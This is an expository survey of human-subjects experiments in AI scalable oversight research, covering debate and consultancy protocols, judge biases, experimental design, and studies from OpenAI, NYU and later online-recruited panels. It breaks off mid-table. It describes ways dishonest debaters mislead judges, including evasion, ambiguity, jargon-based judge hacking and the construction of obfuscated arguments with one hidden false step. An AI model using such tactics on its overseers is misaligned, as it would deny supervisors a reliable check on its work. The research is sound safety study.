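# Human-subjects experimental skills in scalable oversight research

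## Why scalable oversight research runs experiments on people

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. Companies train today's language models partly on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This method becomes less reliable when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives a simple example in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, in which a model writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

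Scalable oversight methods try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones that people make reliably, or to give the person judging some help, often from another AI system. Whether a method works depends on how people behave when they use it, including whether they follow the argument, are persuaded by a confident tone, or get bored halfway through. Machine-learning courses rarely cover these questions, and the experiments that answer them are more like psychology than computer science.

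### One question, several protocols

Suppose someone asks an AI system where to go on holiday. If the system answers only "Bali", the person has to accept or reject the suggestion based on what they already know.

In a *debate*, two AI systems (the debaters) defend opposing answers, and a person (the *judge*) reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has nothing to add, and Bali wins. The judge didn't know about the passport problem or the expedited service,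 but can weigh both once the debaters raise them.

The debate could have taken many other paths, such as arguments about the heat, the flight or the jet lag, but the judge reads only one path through this tree of possible arguments. If the debaters are good at foreseeing which lines of argument they would lose, that path is evidence about all the others, which is how debate is supposed to reduce human effort.

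*Consultancy* is the usual comparison. The experimenters pick an answer, which may be right or wrong, and a single adviser argues for it to the judge, who can ask questions. An adviser who has to defend Alaska will tell the traveller about the passport, but probably won't mention expedited service unless asked. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, treat consultancy as a simulation of ordinary human feedback, with one persuasive source and no opponent. As their title suggests, the judge can also be a weaker language model.

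### What training does with a judge's mistakes

In debate training, the judge's verdict is the reward, so training strengthens whatever the winning debater did. Irving and Askell hypothesize that the best way to play this game is to give true, useful answers. But an answer's truth affects the reward only if it affects the judge's verdict. A system that learns from human verdicts might learn no standard of truth other than what people say is best, so it can mislead people without anything like an intention to deceive.

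The effect of a judge's mistakes on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose a judge picks the honest side in 80 of 100 debates, and the 20 mistakes are scattered at random. A debater who always argues honestly wins 80% of the time against a liar, so training still pushes towards honesty, with some noise. Now suppose all 20 mistakes fall on debates where the liar used impressive jargon. A debater can learn this pattern, and once it uses jargon in every debate, the 20% error rate no longer predicts how often the judge will be wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make the same distinction: they expect random errors to average out over training and worry about systematic ones. Carro and colleagues use the term *judge hacking* for the exploitation of a judge's biases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*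 (2026) extends the concern to AI agents that do safety research themselves, where many tasks are hard to supervise and human approval does not indicate correctness.

There is some direct evidence that people are exploitable in this way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in a detective story, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then regenerated one side's arguments to exploit a known human weakness, using padding, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or an ordering meant to anchor the reader on an early claim. Across 369 participants, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They altered the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so the shift measures the effect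 of the rhetoric regardless of which side was right.

The 8.6-point figure has two limits. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own, and the researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the figure applies to arguments already selected for persuasiveness. The second limit is less reassuring than it seems, because training on verdicts selects arguments in roughly the same way.

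Help from an AI system does not automatically make a human judge more reliable either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related questions. On the questions that one model got wrong, which are the cases where a human overseer is supposed to help, panels of three raters were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time with that model's suggestions. Their accuracy over all questions barely changed.

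### The case Irving and Askell made

Irving and Askell started from this dependence on the judge. They describe debate as an amplifier. An honest debater can help judges who will drop a bias once someone points it out, or who can check a fact but don't know where to look. Other judges welcome any statement that flatters their bias and dismiss the evidence against it. With a judge like that, the debater who plays best may be thoroughly malicious. If this picture is right, debate works only for judges above some level of ability. Askell called this level the "positive amplification threshold" in a 2018 talk and said it was speculative. In their 2019 paper, Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition". They add that the region between where debate fails and where it works could be very wide, and that the level could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall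 short on many of them.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which they bring up when discussing teams of judges, is an example of such a threshold. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That is about 0.65 for *p* = 0.6 and about 0.35 for *p* = 0.4. Voting improves accuracy when *p* is above one half and reduces it when *p* is below, and this threshold follows from the algebra. The threshold for debate depends on what people find convincing, so researchers have to measure it and can't derive it from the rules of the game.

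In 2019, no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, proposed using people instead. Two human debaters stand in for the machines and a third person judges, which makes the debate a social science experiment that needs no machine learning. The idea borrows from the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, where a person secretly plays the part of the computer, except that here everyone knows the debaters are human. Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal debates of this kind.

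Human stand-ins may not debate well enough to test the method. The experiment is meant to find out whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which requires skilled debaters. With untrained debaters, honesty may win only because most people lie badly, whereas practice would have taught them to lie successfully. Irving and Askell most feared this kind of error, in which an experiment wrongly supports a method. They suggested training the debaters and keeping the ones who win, but conceded that there might always be a better liar.

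They also answered the objection that results about 2019-style debate between humans would be useless once the technology moved on: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That has held up fairly well. Language models can now debate, and both Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used them as debaters, so the original reason for human debaters has mostly gone, but the question about the judge remains. AISI still recommends human participants for any protocol that language models can't yet carry out.

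### What makes a good question to debate

The holiday question would not work as an experiment, because nobody can show that Alaska was the wrong answer. Experimenters need *ground truth*, an answer they treat as correct when they score the judges. This need conflicts with the purpose of debate, which is meant for questions where no such answer is available. If one were available, developers could train on it directly. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge doesn't. They also listed other requirements for a task, most of which guard against meaningless results.

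| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Questions where nobody can score the verdict |
| The false answer is plausible | Easy wins for honesty; Askell's example is asking whether it is raining when the judge can look outside |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Questions where simply asking the judge would do as well |
| A complete proof is too long for the debate | Questions that one debater can settle alone, whatever the opponent does |
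| The judge can check some facts | One person's word against another's, as with a coin flip that only the debaters saw |
| There are no "tells" | Wins that come from a human liar's voice, eye contact or hesitation, which an AI system wouldn't show |
| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Studies too small to separate an effect from luck |

They would also have liked tasks that target a known bias, such as racial bias or a weakness with statistics, and tasks that resemble real work in science or ethics. They didn't expect any one experiment to meet all of these criteria. A question has to be neither too hard nor too easy. People with enough expertise to debate an interesting topic may be bad at lying about it, and there are few of them.

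Recent studies trade off reliable ground truth against realism. The most common way to ensure that debaters know more than the judge is *information asymmetry*, where the debaters see material, such as a source text, that the judge cannot. Liu and colleagues did this with their detective stories, which the judges knew only through the debate. Each story's solution supplies a firm ground truth, but solving a puzzle is not much like overseeing an AI system. Carro and colleagues wanted a more realistic task, so they used little-known scientific and technological developments. They gave the debaters no privileged access to the answer and relied on the gap in knowledge between a strong model and lay judges. Their ground truth is less certain because they wrote the true and false statements themselves and no domain expert verified them.

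### The 2026 restatement

Irving returned to the argument seven years later in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), written with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and two others. The 2019 paper concentrated on the judge in a debate, while the 2026 paper points out that human judgement enters at every stage of making a model safe: people curate the training data, express the preferences the model learns from, audit the finished system and monitor it in use. It calls the cognitive and social properties of those judgements "strikingly under-examined" and names five bottlenecks in human supervision.

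- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, three of the same authors give examples: an early number skews later estimates, and an irrelevant third option changes which of two others people prefer.
- **Plural and contested values.** People disagree about what a good output is, and more thought does not always bring them together.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** AISI describes an auditor watching a stream of AI actions that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one.
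- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** It is hard to work out what would have happened had the system acted differently.
- **Expertise-limited verification.** The supervisor lacks the knowledge to check the work, as with the code that nobody can evaluate by reading it.

The experiments on debate and consultancy mainly address the first and last of these. Contested values are the hardest to study in this type of experiment because there is no ground truth to score participants against.

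Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI system trained through debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. One of the key assumptions in their case is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, and they would support it by running trial debates with people. They expect this to be among the most challenging parts of the argument, and they admit that nobody yet knows how small the systematic error has to be.

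### Experiments and benchmark runs

Irving and Askell doubted that an absolute result about one form of debate would carry over to future AI systems. They had more hope for relative results, where one form reliably beats another, so the research centers on comparisons.

A *condition* is one version of the procedure. Carro and colleagues had five: consultancy, two forms of debate before a single judge, and two in which judges also discussed the case, either with other people or with language models. A *control* is a condition that leaves out the thing under test. Liu and colleagues used the unaltered debate about each story as their control. Without it, they could not have told whether a strong vote against one suspect was due to the jargon or to the suspect looking guilty anyway.

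*Random assignment* means that chance decides which participant gets which condition. If people could choose, the patient ones might pick the long debates, and the results would then partly measure patience. Researchers can't randomly assign some differences, such as the beliefs people already hold. Carro and colleagues compared judges who started with a correct belief about the topic against judges who started with a false one, and those two groups may also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe their comparison of assisted and unassisted raters as observational, so the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% does not by itself prove that the assistance caused it.

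In a *between-subjects* design each participant sees one condition, while in a *within-subjects* design each sees several. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each participant serves as their own comparison, so differences between individuals largely cancel out. But what someone sees first affects how they respond to what comes after, so Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single debate. They also asked for an answer before and after the debate, which adds a within-subjects comparison to a between-subjects study. The consultancy group provides a check on this comparison, because any improvement that came simply from answering a second time would appear there too.

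Most machine-learning researchers are more used to running benchmarks than experiments on people. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and the model can start afresh on each one. If the prompt has a mistake, the researcher fixes it and runs the list again. Experiments on models can also be much larger. Carro and colleagues gathered more than 75,000 decisions from language-model judges and 507 from people.

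People get tired, so the same team limited debaters to 100 words a turn to keep the judges' attention. Liu and colleagues made participants wait a minimum time on every turn, and still excluded 31 of 400 for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. People also learn, so a judge who has just caught one debater bluffing is warier of the next. They guess what the researchers are studying, so Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, because asking earlier would have made everyone look for it. A participant who knows the culprit can't judge that story again, so a badly worded instruction can mean recruiting and paying a whole new group.

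Irving and Askell concluded that a background in machine learning was not enough to run such studies, and called for social scientists to join in. The skills needed include recruitment, experimental design and measuring agreement. Recruitment means finding people who resemble the intended judges, screening them, paying them and getting ethical approval. Design covers the choice of task, conditions and controls. Measuring agreement matters when a study combines several people's ratings, as Shi and colleagues did by taking the most common answer among three raters. How far to trust such an answer depends partly on inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different people give the same item the same rating beyond what chance would produce. Inter-rater reliability matters most where there is no answer key.

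The last is statistics, much of which has to happen before data collection. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, a probability called power. They also had to allow for judges who had discussed a case in the same room. The opinions of four people who have just persuaded one another aren't independent, and an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate how certain the result is.

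## Experiments with trained human debaters and judges

The first trial debates were informal and took place among people at OpenAI, where Irving and Askell then worked. They mostly produced lessons about the rules of debate. Later groups spent months running debates, and one at New York University collected enough of them to measure how often judges got the answer right.

### Irving and Askell's trial debates

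The simplest trial was a game about a photograph. A web version came out alongside OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which introduced the method. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One argues for the true animal while the other lies, and both can draw rectangles to mark where they claim an ear or a paw is. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. The honest debater tries to narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller patches of the image until one pixel settles it.

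The honest debater usually won in informal play, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a reason to distrust this result. A judge can ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as they can. The honest player reads them off, while the liar has to invent them quickly, which is difficult for people but might not be for an AI system. The honest player's wins could therefore depend on a human weakness, so Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version without more careful experimental design.

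Experts also debated questions in theoretical computer science. An early debate was about whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. To keep tone of voice and hesitation from influencing the judges, the debaters wrote a transcript with very little input from a layperson, then showed it to several other lay judges. Even the layperson who had been in the room misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix.

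In the next debate, the team let a judge ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit has any input that makes its output true. Live questions brought back the risk that the judge could tell who was lying from their face, so the team again showed the finished transcript to other people. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia and lie about everything else. Nobody could take back a move, because an earlier debate that allowed this had lasted many hours.

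Every judge picked the honest debater this time. But the question had changed along with the rules, and Irving and Askell say the transcript is an illustration, not data. Nobody had proved an answer to the question either, so what both debaters believed in 2019 served as ground truth. The trial did show that a pilot can expose a bad design with little effort. One failed debate was enough to reveal that when the judge stays silent, the honest debater has to argue without knowing what the judge is thinking.

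### Physics debates at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI took the idea further in the second half of 2019. According to Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), the team first planned a fairly conventional study. Debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge the transcripts in large numbers. The team would compare judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong.

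The online workers rushed, but the debates also didn't work reliably when the team recruited very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. So the team dropped the statistical comparisons and set a target that judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They ran some debates, worked out exactly how the dishonest debater had misled the judge, changed the rules, and repeated the process. If a version seemed to work, they tried harder to break it.

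Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics and mislead nearly everyone. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team had to choose questions carefully. They had to drop one about slinkies because videos showed what the toy does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could convincingly explain why. Other questions turned out to have a reasonable case for a second answer once someone tried to argue the wrong side.

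In free-text debates, the liar's best move was evasion. A liar could pretend not to understand a question, answer it with another question, and steer the conversation away from the weak part of the argument. The team responded with a structured format in which one disputed claim is selected at the end of each round, and the next round is only about that claim. The winner of the last round wins the debate.

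This made ambiguity more useful to the liar. Suppose the liar argues that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with its air, or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the total displacement increased, and it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater attacks, the liar can choose the meaning that makes that step true. Explaining the trick to a judge within 250 characters is hard, and the honest debater's own statements are ambiguous too, so the judge can't simply penalize ambiguity.

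The team responded with *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the original statement. The opponent might ask, for example, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't tailor its reply. The honest debater then attacks the step that is false under the copy's stated meaning or, if the copy's answers vary, shows the judge the contradiction.

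This works for software, which the experimenters can copy. For people, the team devised substitutes. In one, the debaters replay the debate from the disputed statement whenever an answer surprises the opponent. In another, a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement answers from the debater's notes, which gives debaters a reason to write clear notes. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, based on several worked examples.

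It also helps in theory, by extending the problems that a judge limited to short checks can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE problems are solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. NEXP is believed to be a larger class, and even checking a solution to one of its problems may take exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Arguments with one bad step

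Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, and Barnes ran into this limit while playing both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that the distances had to be equal without friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, led to the wrong answer, and Barnes couldn't find the error, even though the rules count an argument as correct if nobody can fault it.

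Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call these *obfuscated arguments* and describe how to construct one. A liar defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is wrong, but neither debater knows which. If A is true, it can't imply something false, and if A is false, the first assertion is wrong.

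The liar then splits each assertion in two again, so that a true assertion gives two true parts and a false one gives one true part and one false part. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ small claims and only one is false, so ten rounds produce one false claim among 1,024. The honest debater knows that something is wrong but can only guess where, and a judge who checks a claim at random will almost always find it true.

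Honest arguments can be long and fragile too, and a dishonest debater can claim just as plausibly that they must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. The team could fix evasion and ambiguity by changing the rules, but had no fix for this problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be able to verify arguments that are short, or robust enough to survive a few errors.

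In an interview on Filan's podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021), Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work. The team had written a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over, and judged that people could get good at making them with practice. Barnes did not think this should necessarily convince anybody else. The method is reasonable for finding flaws, since one reliable exploit is enough to defeat a protocol and researchers can spot it without a large sample. It can't show how often judges would fall for the exploit, or that a protocol with no known exploit is safe.

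OpenAI's format also relied on a judge being able to rule on a small piece of an argument. Ought, a nonprofit research group, studied a similar idea called *factored cognition*, which asks whether a group can do a complex task when each member sees only a little of it. Ought (2018) built one web app in which people broke questions into sub-questions, and another that let them divide up the work however they liked. Ought (2020) tested short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when the arguments weren't broken down, but they beat chance when the arguments were broken down by one or two levels, because they spotted implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims. Ought called its analysis exploratory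 and acknowledged problems with the method. The result is encouraging for ordinary bad arguments, but less so for obfuscated arguments, in which no single step looks implausible.

### The New York University experiment

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), all 19 participants both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates hired from a university debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

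The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The texts in this experiment were science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The researchers kept questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone with unlimited time got right. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Outside knowledge helped little because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

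Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified as genuine. The judge could comment and ask questions after every round, and decided when to stop. Consultants, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, got twice the space so that the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate.

The researchers settled much of this by playing the game themselves in autumn 2022. They tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and had the same problem as Irving and Askell: honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been and stopped too early, while judges had basic confusions that nobody addressed. Both debaters also wrote their opening statements at the same time, so that the liar had to invent a story without first seeing the honest one. Since liars often took longer to write, the judge saw neither speech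 until both were submitted. The work took nearly a year from the first pilots to final results.

The instructions to judges also had to change. OpenAI's judges had to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so a clear lie lost the debate. This rule makes sense if honest debaters never say anything false, but at New York University they misread stories, and at least one lied on purpose because it seemed like good tactics. Michael and colleagues instead told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Judges still tended to vote against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

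Participants earned an hourly wage regardless of the result, and competed for places on leaderboards. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds requested. The first term rewards judges for reporting their true confidence. The second penalizes long debates, because debaters with unlimited rounds would end up quoting the entire story. Debaters were not penalized for extra rounds, because one who expected to lose might have argued badly to end the debate sooner.

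Training continued throughout the study. Judges learned the right answer after each debate, everyone filled in a feedback form, and later the group met regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong. One lesson was that in consultancy, a judge who asks for evidence supporting the other answer lets a dishonest consultant say there isn't any. A request for evidence *against* the other answer is harder to evade.

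### What the judges got right

The group completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some of them, the debater or consultant was GPT-4, then a leading language model.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

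The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). A rough calculation from the session counts gives 95% intervals of about 78% to 89% for debate and 64% to 82% for consultancy. This calculation treats the sessions as independent, which they weren't, because the same judges and stories recurred. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges, the *p*-value was 0.0487.

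A bigger worry is that the team only developed the consultancy condition in June, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over the year. When regular feedback sessions started, the participants were already experienced at judging debates but still learning how to judge consultancies. Some of the ten points may therefore reflect more practice at judging debates. Random assignment from the start would have ruled this out.

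The rest of the data does fit the idea that an opponent helps. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8% for consultancies. Under the study's scoring rule, a judge who answered "50:50" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancy, which is worse, and −0.89 in human debate, which is better.

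When GPT-4 played the expert, debate and consultancy performed about equally well. The model was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to catch and catching one was enough to decide the question. Irving and Askell had worried about the same weakness in human debaters. This result is weak evidence about how well current models lie.

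### Reading the failures

Michael and colleagues went back through every human session in which the judge chose wrongly and tagged what had happened. A session could have several tags. The most informative ones were these:

| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
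| The liar played to the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% |

These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so 46% is roughly eleven debates. The four researchers who did the tagging had also debated and judged in the study, and they knew how each session had ended. Another group might well attribute the errors differently.

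Even so, some of the entries point to simple fixes. A third of the mistaken verdicts in debates came too early for anyone to answer the judge's final reasoning, counting those from judges who stopped immediately after changing their minds. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round in such cases, or rewarding accuracy more heavily. They had chosen the 0.05 penalty so that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round that added just two points of confidence. The judges stopped early anyway, possibly because another round also took time and effort, which the formula left out.

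The failures in consultancy look harder to repair than those in debate. When a consultant hides the decisive passage, the judge must guess that it exists and ask for it. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as experts become better at hiding things, whereas an honest debater who overlooks evidence should improve with skill. Their argument leaves out the dishonest debater, who would also improve.

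### What a small panel leaves open

Results from nineteen experienced debaters can't show how ordinary people would judge. These judges had months of feedback, and they had argued for wrong answers themselves, so they knew the tactics dishonest debaters use. Their accuracy still varied a lot. The top two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half reached at least 90%, so the 84% average depends heavily on who was on the panel. The supply of such people is also limited. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the team had hired half of the university's debate team. Studying untrained judges takes far more participants, so other studies have recruited them online.

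Good judges don't guarantee a good result either, as OpenAI's physics debates had shown. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their task may have been easier because a few certified quotations can often settle a question about a story. A physics problem can depend on concepts the judge has never encountered, and there may be no passage to quote.

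It is also unclear whether a better liar would have won more often. Michael and colleagues concede that their judges' accuracy may be due in part to mistakes by the dishonest debaters. Transcripts don't help much in finding these mistakes, because the reader has to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. An honest debater's mistakes are easier to find, since a reader who knows the story can see which quotation the debater should have used. The error analysis also covered only the sessions in which the judge was wrong, so it left out the debates that a liar lost but might have won.

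OpenAI had tried to solve this problem through recruitment. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020), Barnes asked for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and who believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win. They would face trained honest debaters, first in a small pilot to find flaws in the procedure. The honest debaters were to earn $30 an hour, ideally working at least five hours a week for two months or more. The dishonest debaters would initially be unpaid, although Barnes said they might later be offered prizes for winning. If the main concern is that dishonest debaters aren't trying hard enough, they should probably be offered money from the start.

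Michael and colleagues doubt that human debaters can settle the matter. They think it may require AI systems that debate well and have been trained hard enough to find lies that win debates, if any exist.

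## Debate experiments with judges recruited online

Language models can now write both sides of a debate, so researchers need to recruit only judges, not university debaters. Someone recruited through a website can read a debate and vote on it in about ten minutes. The panel at New York University had 19 members. Two later studies, the first with 68 judges and the second with 507, both reported that debate makes people more accurate. How much it helps depends heavily on how the researchers chose their judges and what they compared debate with.

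### Debates about hidden stories

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two workshop papers, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and then *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Both studied debates about QuALITY, the set of reading-comprehension questions that Michael and colleagues later used. Carro and colleagues describe both as tests of short debates without full access to the information.

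The New York University debates lasted longer, and the debaters had a whole story that the judge couldn't read. The comparison was also easier. Michael and colleagues tested whether a debate was better than listening to a single adviser who was lying half the time, while Parrish and colleagues tested whether a debate helped people at all. A debate could be better than that adviser and still not help people, so the results don't contradict each other.

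In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden stories but used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and consultant. They generated sixteen candidates for each argument and used the best. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy after debates and outperformed language-model judges under every protocol.

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient but odd way to simulate a gap in expertise. The debater's only sure advantage is having read the story, whereas an advanced AI system might also reason better than its supervisor or know more about the world. Judges also have no prior opinions about a story they have never read, but people who supervise AI systems will often start with opinions, some of them wrong.

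### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected judges based on their opinions. They surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Several rounds of screening left 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. Judges counted as sceptical if they believed that the virus is man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

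The judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o screened the dataset against six criteria, several of them from Irving and Askell's list, including plausible false answers and no stylistic tells, and the researchers made the final selection by hand.

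GPT-4o also played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers gave it web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false side. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, and the judge had to write a response of at least 50 characters in each, which could include questions. Then the judge answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, with these results:

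| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and only 4.7 among sceptics. Debate added about seven points in both groups, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better.

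Much of this comes from the sessions in which a consultant attacked a correct answer. Mainstream judges who started out right kept their answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official health advice also distrust a chatbot. The gap could also be due to chance, since these figures come from 76 and 64 sessions. The effect of debate didn't differ significantly with the judge's beliefs (*p* = 0.13). Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics isn't significant either (*p* = 0.2), although one figure caption in the paper gives *p* < 0.01.

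Recruiting judges by belief also had less effect than one might expect. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges. Someone can believe that the virus came from a laboratory and still know that a surgical mask filters better than a cloth one. The study is therefore better evidence about judges with unusual general views than about judges who are firmly wrong about the question in front of them.

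Rahman and colleagues also measured judges' calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25, so after consultancy the judges would have scored better by giving that answer every time.

The absolute scores may be unreliable. A person who guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time and should report 50, but on a scale from 0 to 100 many guessers will choose a number near zero. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable because judges used the same scale for both.

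The order of the sessions is a larger problem. All 68 judges did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group and had already practised for several sessions. The similar accuracy of first answers in debate and consultancy doesn't rule out these differences, because a first answer measures what people know rather than how well they weigh arguments. Comparing the same 51 people's consultancies and debates would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

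At New York University the debates came first, but that left judges with less practice at consultancy. The schedule therefore favoured debate in both studies.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change. It reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics, so the lead on climate is presumably the smaller of the two.

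### One debate per person

In a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by giving each participant a single session. They also measured each person's beliefs about the specific topic instead of relying on general attitudes.

The material covers ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each topic has one true and one false general statement, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. A participant might first say whether humans have built aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound, and then whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. People who chose the true general statement counted as *grounded* and the others as *erroneous*. About two-thirds of participants gave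 a specific answer that matched their general belief.

Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote each round's arguments at the same time, as the New York University debaters did with their opening statements, but readers may still favour whichever argument they read first or last. The researchers therefore made two versions of every debate with the arguments in opposite orders. The main differences from the earlier studies were these:

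| Choice | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
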